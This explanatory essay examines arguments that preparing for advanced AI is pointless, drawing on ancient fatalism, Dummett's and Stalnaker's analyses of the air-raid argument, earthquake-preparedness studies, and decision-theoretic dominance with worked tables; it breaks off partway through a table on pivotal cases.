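# Arguments that preparing for advanced AI is pointless under every scenario

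## What is being claimed when preparation for AI is called pointless

Preparation for advanced AI is the work people do, before very capable artificial intelligence arrives, to make its arrival go better. It takes in technical research, laws, institutions and restraint in building the systems themselves. Some people regard part or all of this work as pointless, and they often reach that view by dividing the future into cases and finding the work useless in each one. A complete example takes three lines:

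- If superintelligence turns out misaligned, it will take over, and nothing else will matter.
- If superintelligence turns out aligned, it will solve the other problems.
- So there is no need to prepare for anything except alignment.

Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means getting an AI system, even a very capable one, to pursue what its developers or users intend; a misaligned system pursues something else. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) present much the same argument as a sceptic's response to their own proposals, and they reply that some problems will arrive before any superintelligence that could help with them. Others make the argument in earnest. One commenter on the online essay *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* wrote that a superintelligence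 with adequate values would probably solve the remaining problems, and that if it came out badly misaligned there would be "nothing we can do about that or anything else". The commenter concluded that alignment remains the most important problem, which is milder than the third line above and leaves room for some work on other problems.

### The form of the argument

An argument of this kind, here called an either-way argument, has a fixed skeleton. Let P be some piece of preparation.

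1. Either A or B will happen.
2. If A happens, P does no good.
3. If B happens, P does no good.
4. So P does no good, and nobody should bother with it.

An either-way argument can have more than two cases, and P can be almost anything. In *We're all in this together*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good), P is gathering money and power. The post argues that resources will be useless if everyone dies and useless if the future is a utopia, even for the head of OpenAI. It makes one exception: resources are worth having now if they influence which of the two futures comes about. The three-line example makes the same exception, since it doesn't call alignment work pointless. Other either-way arguments make no exception and take alignment work itself as P.

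This form of argument is appealing partly because it doesn't require a forecast. Someone who puts the chance of misalignment at 90% and someone who puts it at 10% can both accept the three lines and reach the same conclusion, because P is judged pointless in either case. If P also takes any money or effort, skipping it is better in both cases. Decision theorists call the rule behind this step dominance, and they attach a condition to its use.

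An argument this brief leaves most of its premises unstated, which is normal in talk about AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman interview podcast had said about the risks and effects of AI. They extracted 1,943 conclusions, each typically resting on four to seven premises, and for 76% of the conclusions the speaker had left at least one premise unstated. The three-line example leaves out several: that superintelligence will arrive, that it will be clearly aligned or clearly misaligned, that the other problems can wait until then, and that whoever controls an aligned superintelligence will use it to work on those problems.

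### What people expect, and what they do about it

"Advanced AI" is a loose term for systems well beyond those now in use. The starting point is general-purpose AI, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, unlike a chess program. A common further threshold is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MacAskill and Moorhouse define as a system that performs at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Superintelligence is a level beyond AGI.

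An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress in which AI does most of the research that improves AI. Better systems find better training methods, which produce still better systems. Whether this loop continues depends on how much each round of research improves performance. If a first generation of digital researchers finds ways to double the performance of the next, but that generation manages only a 1.5-fold improvement, progress speeds up briefly and then slows. Rapid, sustained progress requires each doubling of research effort to at least double performance, many times over. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that most inventions fail this test. The Xerox 914 of 1959, the first successful plain-paper copier, presumably saved time for the Xerox engineers designing its successors, but it did not lead to accelerating progress in photocopiers. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the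 chance of an accelerating loop in AI software at roughly even.

The speed of change is a large part of why people want to prepare for advanced AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what would have happened if the technological and political events of the century after 1925 had been compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, but the people handling it would have thought no faster than they did in 1962, and their institutions would have worked at close to their usual pace.

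By December 2026 AI systems are producing major research results and speeding up the research that improves them. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of a language that computers can check, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Earlier that month the evaluation organisation METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed (summarised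 in Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by a second METR team (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Preparation covers more than the word "safety" suggests. Technical work includes alignment research and deciding what an aligned system should do in awkward cases. For example, if developers train a system both to obey the US Constitution and to follow the president's orders, they must decide how confident it should be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses. Legal work includes requiring tests before release, setting rules for claiming resources in space, and settling whether digital minds have rights. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose institutional measures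 such as training civil servants to use AI, spreading data centres across several democratic countries, and agreeing in advance on a "trigger point" that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI having automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. Restraint can mean that developers slow down or stop, or that researchers refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines.

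These activities differ in cost and in how they are supposed to help, so a case against one may not apply to the others. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, for example, addresses problems that would remain even if alignment succeeded, including misuse, the welfare of AI systems, permanent mass unemployment, and a gradual loss of human influence. It argues that ordinary research will not solve these problems in time if transformative AI comes within a decade, since some resemble philosophical questions that have seen little progress in 300 years, and that failure on even one could be catastrophic. The essay still recommends one form of preparation, a pause in frontier AI development, though it expresses doubts about whether a pause is achievable.

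### Three meanings of "pointless"

People who call preparation pointless may mean any of three things, and they sometimes switch between them. Some invented figures help to separate the three. Suppose a good outcome from advanced AI is worth $1 trillion more to a country than a bad one, the chance of the good outcome is 60% if the country does nothing, and a programme of preparation costs $5 billion.

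The strongest claim is that preparation changes nothing, so the chance stays at 60% with or without the programme. This causal claim is sweeping because it has to hold for every form of preparation it covers. The relevant evidence is about whether the outcome responds to research, law or restraint at all, and whether comparable efforts in the past changed anything. Someone defending the claim does not need to put a price on anything, because any money spent on a programme with no effect is wasted.

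A weaker claim is that preparation changes something but costs more than it is worth. Suppose the programme raises the chance from 60% to 60.1%. A tenth of a percentage point of $1 trillion is $1 billion, so the country would be paying five dollars for every dollar of benefit. Judging this claim requires estimates of how likely the problem is, how much the programme reduces it, and what else the money could do. It also requires a value judgement about how bad the bad outcome would be. A change in any of the estimates can change the answer considerably. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes an AI safety researcher who is fairly sure that alignment will be solved by default, but whom people tell to keep working for the sake of the remaining 1% chance that it will not. According to the post, 1% of something huge is still huge, but the work has become "arguably 100x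 less important", and people should feel free to respond to that. A researcher in this position might reasonably leave for another field without believing that his work had no effect.

The remaining claim is that preparation should happen later or be done by someone else. Suppose $5 billion spent today raises the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point, worth $10 billion, while the same sum spent in five years would raise it by three points, worth $30 billion. Preparing today is then better than never preparing but worse than waiting. The useful evidence is about how much better the tools will become, how much time will be left when they do, and whether the people meant to take over the task will do it. Governments face a general form of this question, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while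 those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

An argument for leaving tasks to AI can also call for more work now. *AI can solve all EA problems so why keep focusing on them*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes leaving causes other than AI safety to a future superintelligence. Its author doubts that human labour can solve alignment any time soon, but still asks for more time and money for AI safety, particularly for getting AI systems to do the alignment research.

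Koçak and colleagues observe that new evidence can update disagreements over forecasts, and that research and critical tests can narrow disagreements over causes, but that disagreements over values or definitions call for translation, reframing or negotiation. In the debate about whether AI threatens human survival, they traced about 40% of the root disagreements to causes, 26% to forecasts and 11% to values. If disputes about preparation follow the same pattern, evidence should help resolve many of them.

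### The versions

There are seven recurring arguments that preparing for advanced AI is pointless. Some explicitly divide the future into cases, and others can easily be restated that way.

- Fatalism: what will happen will happen whatever anyone does, so preparing for it cannot alter it.
- Easy or impossible: alignment is either so easy that developers will manage it in the ordinary course of their work or so hard that nobody can, and extra effort is wasted both times.
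- Inevitability: someone will build dangerous AI whatever the careful do, a thought that *Unaligned AI is coming regardless* carries to the point of declaring that "any apocalypse that you can plan for isn't really an apocalypse".
- Cancellation by later risks: people who survive one disaster thanks to preparation will only meet another one afterwards, and the benefit will vanish.
- Unforeseeable effects: the long-run consequences of any action are so hard to predict that preparation is as likely to do harm as good.
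- Fixing problems as they appear: engineers learn by building things and repairing what breaks, so work on systems that do not yet exist is premature.
- Leaving the work to future AI: later systems will do the research, and perhaps the governing, far better and more cheaply than people can today.

Fatalism, the easy-or-impossible argument and inevitability are meant to show that preparation changes nothing. People who argue from cancellation or unforeseeable effects accept that it changes something but deny that the change is worth the effort. The arguments for repairing faults as they appear and for leaving the work to AI are about timing, and both depend on somebody eventually doing the work.

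Nobody could hold all seven at once, because some of their premises conflict. Koçak and colleagues compared the views of podcast guests, including the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun. Yampolskiy likens permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, while LeCun expects gradual development and countermeasures to keep the dangers manageable. An opponent of preparation could use a premise from either man, but not from both. The two agree that human extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether the world could recover from a catastrophic failure.

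## The fatalist argument that what will be will be

Fatalism is the broadest of the seven arguments because it does not depend on any fact about AI. The same reasoning would apply equally to wearing a seat belt or seeing a doctor, and the oldest surviving versions of the argument use the example of a doctor.

### The Idle Argument and Chrysippus's reply

In *De Fato* (*On Fate*), written in 44 BC, Cicero reports an argument about a sick person wondering whether to call a doctor. Greek philosophers called it the *argos logos*, or lazy argument, because anyone who followed it would do nothing all their life.

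1. If it is your fate to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is your fate not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is your fate.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The argument doesn't require a belief in fate. Cicero gives a second version that doesn't use the word: if "You will recover" has been true from all eternity, you will recover with or without the doctor, and if it has been false from all eternity, you will not. This version requires only that statements about the future are already true or false. *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) notes that the argument never had the critical popularity of the philosopher Richard Taylor's famous 1962 argument, but has lasted far longer and still occupies philosophers.

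In antiquity its main targets were the Stoics, who held that fate is a chain of causes that settles everything. Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, replied by distinguishing simple events from compound ones. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, that is a simple event, and he will die then whatever he does. Laius fathering Oedipus is a compound event, because if he is fated to have the child, he is also fated to sleep with a woman. Chrysippus called such events "confatal", or fated together. In the sick person's case, calling the doctor is as much a part of fate as recovering, so the first premise is false.

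*El argumento perezoso y la respuesta de Crisipo* (Soto, 2024) reproduces more of Chrysippus's examples, which the Christian writer Eusebius preserved. In one, someone predicts from the boxer Hegesarchus's excellent guard that he will leave the ring without taking a blow. It would be absurd for Hegesarchus to lower his guard on hearing this, since the prediction was correct only on the assumption that he would keep it up.

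The doctor is a harder case than Laius or Milo, because patients sometimes recover without one. Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, concludes that Chrysippus must have meant that fate joins each event to its actual causes, not only to the things it could never happen without. On this reading, a doctor is useless to some patients and essential to others, and it takes medical knowledge to know which patients are which.

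Soto argues that the reply explains how present actions produce future results, but not why someone who believes both are settled would be motivated to act. Hildebrandt reports a related objection from the philosopher Tad Brennan, that deliberating makes no sense unless one can choose between at least two options. She answers for Chrysippus that both options are open to the person deliberating, in the sense that nothing except that person's own nature prevents them from taking either. The ancient sceptic Carneades rejected Chrysippus's approach altogether. He argued that if earlier causes bind everything together, nothing is in our power. But some things are in our power, he said, so not everything happens by fate.

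Chrysippus answered this last kind of worry by comparing people to a cylinder on a slope. Someone has to push the cylinder, but it rolls because of its shape. In the same way, events prompt people to act, but their characters determine what they do. Philosophers still dispute whether that is enough for free will or moral responsibility. But the Idle Argument was only about whether calling the doctor is useless, and doubting free will gives a patient no reason to think that medicine doesn't work.

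### Dummett's air raid

The philosopher Michael Dummett wrote in *Bringing About the Past* (1964) that the argument was very popular in London during the bombing of the Second World War. In his example, the siren sounds, someone sets off for the shelter, and a fatalist objects that either a bomb is going to kill you or it isn't. If it is, any precautions will be ineffective, and if it isn't, they will be superfluous, so it is pointless to take any. People even applied the idea to individual bombs, saying that one that was going to kill you "had your number on it" and that you could safely ignore the rest.

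Dummett accepts the fatalist's first step, that either you will die in the raid or you will not. Some philosophers reject it because they think statements about an undecided future are not yet true or false. Dummett thinks this doesn't help, because the fatalist can start again with "either the statement 'You will die in this raid' will become true, or it will become false".

The fatalist next moves from "You will not die" to "If you take no precautions, you will not die". Whether this follows depends on the meaning of "if". Logicians use a weak sense, the material conditional, in which "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. In that sense the whole sentence is true whenever B is true, so the step is valid, and Dummett allows it.

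The problem comes later in the argument. Suppose that Ann goes to the shelter and survives, while a bomb destroys her bedroom. Since she did take precautions, "Ann takes no precautions" is false, and in the weak sense every conditional that begins with it is true. So "If Ann takes no precautions, she will not die" and "If Ann takes no precautions, she will die" are both true. They sound contradictory, but in this sense of "if" they are compatible.

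Dummett then defines precautions as capable of being effective when two conditionals are true: if I take the precautions I shall not die, and if I do not take them I shall. Both are true of Ann. The fatalist has shown only that a third conditional is also true of her: if she takes no precautions, she will not die. Since all three can be true together, the third is no evidence that her precautions were ineffective, and it does not follow that they were "superfluous".

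A fatalist could use "if" in a stronger sense, to mean what would have happened had Ann stayed in bed. The later step then works, but the earlier one fails, because Ann would have died in bed, and the fact that she actually survived doesn't show otherwise.

| Sense of "if" | Does "She will not die" imply "If she takes no precautions, she will not die"? | Does that imply that precautions are superfluous? |
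|---|---|---|
| Weak: false only when the first part is true and the second false | Yes | No |
| Strong: what would happen if she took none | No | Yes |

Dummett prefers to argue from the weak sense because the strong sense is notoriously hard to define, but this makes his definition of effectiveness very broad. If Bob puts a saucepan on his head on a night when no bomb falls within a mile of him, both conditionals are true of Bob too. Dummett has therefore refuted the fatalist's proof that shelters are useless, but he has not shown that they work, which depends on facts about bombs and concrete.

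### Why the argument is persuasive

Robert Stalnaker, in *Indicative Conditionals* (1975), thought Dummett roughly right but wanted to know why anybody finds the argument convincing. He doubted that people slide between two senses of "if". In his analysis the argument has eight steps:

1. Either I will die in this raid or I will not.
2. Suppose that I will.
3. Then if I take precautions, I will die.
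4. So precautions are ineffective.
5. Suppose instead that I will not.
6. Then if I take no precautions, I will not die.
7. So precautions are unnecessary.
8. So precautions are either ineffective or unnecessary.

Stalnaker separates valid inferences from reasonable ones. An inference is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. It is reasonable if anyone who accepts the premises, in a setting where it is appropriate to assert or suppose them, is committed to the conclusion. For example, a detective who knows only that either the butler or the gardener did it must accept that if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did. This inference is reasonable but not valid. If it were valid, "The butler did it" would prove that if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did, which is absurd.

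Steps 2 to 4 are reasonable in this sense. Someone who had learned that she would die tonight, and had not yet decided about the shelter, would be right to see no point in going. Steps 5 to 7 are likewise reasonable for someone who had learned that she would survive. The fatalist's mistake is to combine the two halves in step 8. This would be safe if each half were valid, because one of the suppositions is true and whatever validly follows from it is true too. But each half is only reasonable, and whether an inference is reasonable depends on what the person accepts. People in an air raid accept that one of the two suppositions is true, but they are not in a position to accept either one in particular.

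A coin under a cup shows the same mistake. If it landed heads, it would be sensible to bet your savings on heads, and if it landed tails, to bet them on tails. It doesn't follow that one of these bets is sensible for a person who can't see the coin. Djordjevic (2020) explains the fatalist argument in a similar way, by distinguishing arguments that preserve truth from arguments that preserve validity.

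Charlow (2022), in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, also takes a simpler objection from earlier philosophers, that reasonable precautions always have a point, which is to reduce risk. People who survive a raid in a shelter would normally think the shelter might have saved them, so it is doubtful from the start that precautions are pointless for everyone who survives. Charlow adds that Stalnaker's diagnosis does not obviously cover a smoker who reasons that smoking is more enjoyable if he gets cancer and also if he doesn't. Each half of his reasoning rests directly on his preferences, and explaining the error takes some decision theory.

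### The same argument about AI

The argument applies to AI with only a few words changed. Either advanced AI will lead to a catastrophe or it will not. If it will, preparation will be ineffective, and if it won't, preparation will be superfluous. Preparation is therefore pointless.

The second half fails as it did for Ann. There may be no catastrophe because researchers find a dangerous flaw in time, or because a government stops a company from releasing a system. The first half is also weaker than it looks. If a catastrophe happens, the preparation people made was not enough, but other preparation might have prevented it.

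Stalnaker's point also applies to AI. Someone who knew that a catastrophe was coming while still deciding whether to act could reasonably conclude that acting was pointless. But nobody has that knowledge about AI. People have only forecasts, many of which are like the one about Hegesarchus. An expert who expects alignment to go well may be assuming that thousands of people will keep working on it, in which case the forecast gives them no reason to stop.

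In conversation the argument often begins "either we're doomed or we're not". "Doomed" can mean that a catastrophe will happen, or that it will happen whatever anyone does. Under the first meaning, the two cases cover every possible future, but it doesn't follow from "we're doomed" that preparation is useless. Under the second, preparation is useless if we're doomed, but "we're not doomed" now includes futures in which a catastrophe will happen unless somebody prevents it.

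Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 equally likely futures. A catastrophe happens in 30 of them whatever people do, and in 50 it never happens. In the other 20, it happens only if people do not prepare. Preparation therefore reduces the number of futures that end in catastrophe from 50 to 30. If nobody prepares, a fatalist looking back from any of those 50 could say that the catastrophe was always going to happen, but preparation would have prevented it in 20 of them.

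The fatalist argument would be the same whether preparation changed the outcome in none of the 100 futures or in all of them, so it is no evidence of how many are pivotal. To show that preparation changes nothing, an opponent has to argue from facts about AI that pivotal cases are absent or very rare. The claims that alignment is either easy or impossible, and that advanced AI is inevitable, are attempts to do that.

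### Determinism, and really having no options left

Some people accept fatalism because they think science supports it. Science might support determinism, the view that everything people do has causes and in turn causes later events, but that is different from fatalism. Hildebrandt breaks the Stoic version of determinism into two claims, that everything has a cause and that each complete set of causal factors can have only one effect. If both are true, the present state of the world settles the whole future. It does not follow that the future would be the same whatever people did, because their actions help produce it.

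A deterministic chess program always chooses the same move in the same position, yet it wins games because it searches through possible moves. Without the search, it would play much worse. Similarly, if determinism is true, existing causes already settle whether a future AI system will be aligned, but they may do so through research that nobody has done yet.

In an interview with *Reason* magazine, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called determinism and fatalism "two completely different notions". He gave the example of a baseball that, in a loose sense, was "going to" hit you in the head until you saw it and ducked. Asked whether President Kennedy's assassination had been going to happen ever since the Big Bang, he replied that no trajectory guaranteed it regardless of what people did. If Kennedy had overslept, for instance, it would not have happened the way it did.

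Sometimes nothing a person can do will change what happens to them. Dennett calls this local fatalism, and his example is someone who has jumped from a bridge and has second thoughts on the way down. Thinking it over a minute earlier would have made a difference, but now it is too late. Local fatalism resembles Chrysippus's simple events, which happen to a person regardless of what that person does. A claim of local fatalism needs evidence from the particular situation, such as the height of the bridge and the absence of a net.

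AI would be a case like this only if nobody could do anything more to change the outcome. Even if Roman Yampolskiy is right that nobody can keep permanent control of a superintelligence, people could still decline to build one. A local fatalist therefore needs the further premise that either nobody can stop one from being built or a system has already escaped human control and nobody can stop it.

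The fatalist must also assume that all the outcomes still possible are equally bad. The jumper has only one outcome ahead, but AI disasters could differ in how many people they kill, how soon they come and whether survivors can recover. A delay of ten years would matter a good deal to everyone alive during those years.

Finally, people would have to know that it was already too late to affect what AI does. Someone in thick fog who cannot tell whether she is standing at the edge of a cliff or already falling should try to step back, because that will save her life if she is still standing and make no difference if she is falling. If there is a 90% chance that it is too late to affect what AI does, effort now is worth a tenth as much as it would be if there were certainly still time. Whether that is enough depends on how much effort is needed and what is at stake.

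Local fatalism may be true of one person and false of a larger group. A passenger in an aeroplane can do almost nothing about a failing engine, but the pilots can do a great deal. Someone with no technical training and no political influence might reasonably think that nothing they do will affect how AI turns out. That would be a reason for them to spend their time on something else, but it wouldn't show that a government or an AI company is equally helpless.

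### What fatalism does to precautions

Around AD 200, the philosopher Alexander of Aphrodisias adapted the Idle Argument to argue that, if nobody can tell whether fate governs everything, it is safer not to believe that it does. People who wrongly believe that they have choices lose nothing, he says, because they were always going to act as they did. But if they wrongly believe in fate, they will neglect things that they could have done. Hildebrandt considers this version the most successful of Alexander's arguments against the Stoics.

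The first half of this repeats the fatalist's own mistake, because a false belief can cause a bad decision even in a world governed by fate. The second half depends on whether fatalism makes people idle. Hildebrandt doubts that many people who accept determinism would conclude that their actions don't affect outcomes. Psychologists who study earthquakes have collected some evidence on the effects of fatalism itself.

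*The effects of news media reports on earthquake attributions and preventability judgments* (McClure and Velluppillai, 2013) reviews a 1986 survey by Turner, Nigg and Paz of people living in an earthquake-prone area. Those who agreed with fatalistic statements, such as "nothing is going to help if there were an earthquake", were significantly less prepared than others. Many residents who said they expected an earthquake soon had no working torch, radio or first-aid kit. The link between fatalism and poor preparation is only a correlation, and people who have done nothing may adopt fatalism afterwards as an excuse.

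McClure and Velluppillai suggest that people overgeneralise by inferring that, because they cannot control an earthquake, they cannot control what it does to them. This mistake differs from the Idle Argument and is easier to correct with facts, because the damage depends heavily on how buildings are designed and strengthened.

John McClure and other psychologists have run a series of experiments to test whether such facts change people's judgments. In the three studies reported in *How information about building design influences causal attributions for earthquake damage* (McClure, Sutton and Wilson, 2007), participants read scenarios based on reports of real earthquakes in Kobe, Japan, and Northridge, California. They judged the damage more preventable when they were told that the damaged buildings were poorly designed than when they were told nothing about design. Being told that undamaged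 buildings were well designed had a less consistent effect.

The 2013 experiment used an earthquake much closer to its participants, a destructive one that had struck Canterbury, New Zealand, two years earlier, where only 28% of households had met the requirements for basic preparation in 2010. McClure and Velluppillai randomly assigned members of the public in central Wellington to read one of two articles, both made up of unaltered extracts from New Zealand newspapers published within a month of the disaster. The fatalistic article described widespread damage and included claims that nobody could have prevented it. The informed article explained that the buildings that failed were mostly older ones without reinforcement, and described how well modern and strengthened buildings had stood up. The analysis covered 75 people, who gave ratings from 1 to 7.

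| Average rating | Fatalistic article | Informed article |
|---|---|---|
| How likely it is that something could have prevented the severe damage | 3.45 | 4.62 |
| How likely it is that strengthening to current codes would have reduced the damage | 4.42 | 5.51 |
| Both preventability questions together | 3.93 | 5.07 |
| How good an explanation poor building design is | 3.92 | 4.78 |

The preventability ratings differed by more than one point on a seven-point scale, a large effect for a single short article. Readers of the two articles did not differ in how much they blamed the earthquake's strength. *The effects of media descriptions on judgements about earthquakes*, a study of 160 students, similarly found that descriptions of general damage led to lower preventability ratings than descriptions of damage to particular buildings.

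These experiments measured opinions about damage that had already happened. They did not check whether readers later bought a torch or strengthened a chimney. An earlier experiment by Cowan, McClure and Wilson, published in 2002, also asked about the value of preparing for earthquakes in general. The more informative reports again made damage seem more preventable, but general fatalism was the same in both groups, and McClure and Velluppillai predicted the same result for their own study. In *NZSM Online*, a New Zealand science magazine, McClure suggested that news agencies could reduce fatalism by changing how they describe earthquake damage. The 2002 result suggests that one such article can persuade people that better buildings would have survived without changing their general view of preparation.

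## When reasoning by cases is valid in decision theory

Someone who would take the train to work if it rained, and also if it didn't, can buy a ticket without checking the forecast. An either-way argument has the same form, which is part of why it sounds sensible. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, gives an exact condition for when this reasoning works.

### Dominance and the sure-thing principle

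Decision theorists set out a choice as a table. Each row is an act, and each column is a state, meaning a way the world might be that, together with the act, fixes the outcome. The numbers are utilities, which measure how much the person choosing values each outcome. The philosopher Michael Titelbaum, in the textbook chapter *Decision Theory*, uses the example of whether to carry an umbrella:

| | Rain | Dry |
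|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0 | −1 |
| Leave it at home | −10 | 0 |

Neither row is better in both columns, so the choice depends on how likely rain is. If the chance is 30%, the expected value of taking the umbrella is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7, and the expected value of leaving it is 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3, so taking it is better. If carrying the umbrella on a dry day were pleasant, worth +1 instead of −1, taking it would be better in both columns, and the choice wouldn't depend on the chance of rain. This is dominance, the rule that if one act is better than another in every state, you should prefer it.

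The statistician L. J. Savage gave the best-known defence of such reasoning in 1954. In his example, a businessman considering whether to buy a property thinks the next presidential election matters to the decision. He realises that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would. So he should buy without knowing who will win. Savage called this the sure-thing principle, and said he knew of almost no other principle of decision that "finds such ready acceptance".

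Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage never made the principle a formal axiom but used it informally to motivate two of his axioms. They prove that each of the two is equivalent to a version of dominance. In one version, learning which column is true settles the outcome completely, while in the other it can leave some uncertainty, as when the businessman knows who has won but not what will happen to interest rates. The principle can therefore apply to a column such as "there is a catastrophe", which covers many different outcomes.

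Reasoning by cases works because an act's expected value is the average of its values in the different columns, weighted by each column's probability. If buying is better than not buying in both columns, and the probabilities are the same for both acts, buying must have the higher average. But if the probabilities differ between the acts, an act can be better in every column and still have the lower average.

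### When the choice changes the odds

Reasoning by cases works in Savage's example because one man's purchase will not swing a presidential election. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey changed the election to one for mayor, and supposed that buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, adds that the businessman thinks a Democratic mayor would be a disaster for the city, whether or not he buys. Buying is then a good deal after the election, whoever has won, but it may be a terrible one beforehand because it makes the disaster more likely.

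Charlow based his example of the smoker on his own decision to stop in 2013. He ranked the four possible outcomes as follows:

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | Third | Best |
| Don't smoke | Worst | Second |

The smoker would have preferred to smoke whether or not he got cancer, but he was still right to stop, because smoking greatly raises the risk of cancer and he much preferred quitting and avoiding cancer to smoking and getting it.

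Jeffrey's own best-known example is nuclear disarmament. A country is choosing whether to arm, and its rival will do the same as it does. War is worse if both have nuclear weapons, and peace is also worse, because of accidents and so on. Titelbaum gives the outcomes these values:

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

Disarming is better by 50 in each column. But people who believe in deterrence think the choice affects the chance of war, which in Titelbaum's figures they put at 10% if both countries arm and 80% if both disarm. Arming then has an expected value of 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10, and disarming has one of 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30, so arming is better.

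This doesn't show that countries should arm. With these values, arming is better only if it lowers the chance of war by more than 50 percentage points, and many people would doubt that it does. If it doesn't change the chance, disarming is better by 50, as the dominance argument concludes. Jeffrey's point was that the argument is missing a premise. *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), a blog post on his book *The Logic of Decision*, quotes him as saying that the probabilities of the conditions must be "the same, no matter which act is performed". A supporter of disarmament could try to supply this premise by arguing, for example, that nuclear weapons cause as many wars by accident as they deter. That would be an empirical claim, which the table doesn't support.

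Pearl restates the sure-thing principle with its missing condition. If someone would prefer act *f* to act *g* on learning that B is true, and also on learning that B is false, they should prefer *f* without knowing about B, provided that B is equally probable under both acts. In the version for groups of people, an action that makes success more likely in every subgroup makes it more likely overall, as long as the action doesn't change how the population divides into subgroups. People sometimes misread medical statistics because they ignore this condition. When doctors get better at detecting a disease, they move some people from the "healthy" group to the "ill" group. These people are less healthy than the rest of the first group but healthier than the rest of the second, so average lifespan rises in both groups even if nobody lives longer.

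Dominance reasoning requires that the act not change the probabilities of the columns. Logical independence is a weaker condition that is easily mistaken for this one. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes it from probabilistic and causal independence. Two claims are logically independent if every combination of them being true or false is possible. Smoking and cancer are logically independent, since some smokers stay healthy and some non-smokers get cancer, and so are shelters and deaths in air raids.

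### One air raid, two tables

Dummett and Stalnaker explained the fatalist's mistake about air raids through the logic of "if". A table shows what is wrong without settling what "if" means. Suppose that someone who stays in bed has a 2% chance of dying in the raid and someone who goes to the shelter has a 0.5% chance. The shelter is cold and crowded, which costs 1 unit of comfort, and death costs 1,000 units. The fatalist draws the table of losses like this:

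| | Killed | Not killed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in bed | 1,000 | 0 | 20 |
| Go to the shelter | 1,001 | 1 | 6 |

Staying in bed has a loss 1 unit smaller in both columns, but its expected loss is more than three times as high. The expected losses in the last column are 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 for bed and 0.005 × 1,001 + 0.995 × 1 = 6 for the shelter. The fatalist would have to use the same chance of death in both rows to make bed the better choice. If both were 2%, for instance, the shelter's expected loss would be 21, which is 1 more than in bed.

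In a table like this, any precaution that takes money or effort looks worse than doing nothing, however well it works. A precaution helps by moving people from the "killed" column to the "not killed" column, and comparing the options within each column leaves out that benefit and counts only the money and effort. The same thing happens if the columns are "AI causes a catastrophe" and "AI does not cause a catastrophe" and the rows are preparing and not preparing.

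We can redraw the table with columns that the choice can't affect, namely whether or not a bomb hits the house. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a hit, which would kill anyone in bed and one in four of the people in the shelter next to the house. The overall risks are the same as before, 2% in bed and 0.5% in the shelter.

| | Bomb hits the house (2%) | Bomb does not hit it (98%) | Expected loss |
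|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in bed | 1,000 | 0 | 20 |
| Go to the shelter | 251 | 1 | 6 |

The bomber's crew don't know who is in bed, so the 2% chance of a hit is the same in both rows and the sure-thing principle applies. But staying in bed is no longer better in both columns, because the shelter is much better if the bomb hits and slightly worse if it doesn't. So the choice depends on the probabilities, as it did with the umbrella.

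### The pivotal-case test

"Bomb hits the house" still leaves open whether the person in the shelter survives. For a complete division of the cases, the states can describe how the outcome depends on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of choice on such states, which he called dependency hypotheses. Epidemiologists have a similar scheme. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* describes how Greenland and Robins, in 1986, sorted people by how they would respond to an exposure: some would get the disease with or without it, some in neither case, some only with the exposure, and some only without it. Applied to the air raid, this gives four kinds of night:

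| Kind of night | Probability | Loss in bed | Loss in the shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed in either place | 0.5% | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Killed only in bed | 1.5% | 1,000 | 1 |
| Killed only in the shelter | 0% | 0 | 1,001 |
| Killed in neither | 98% | 0 | 1 |

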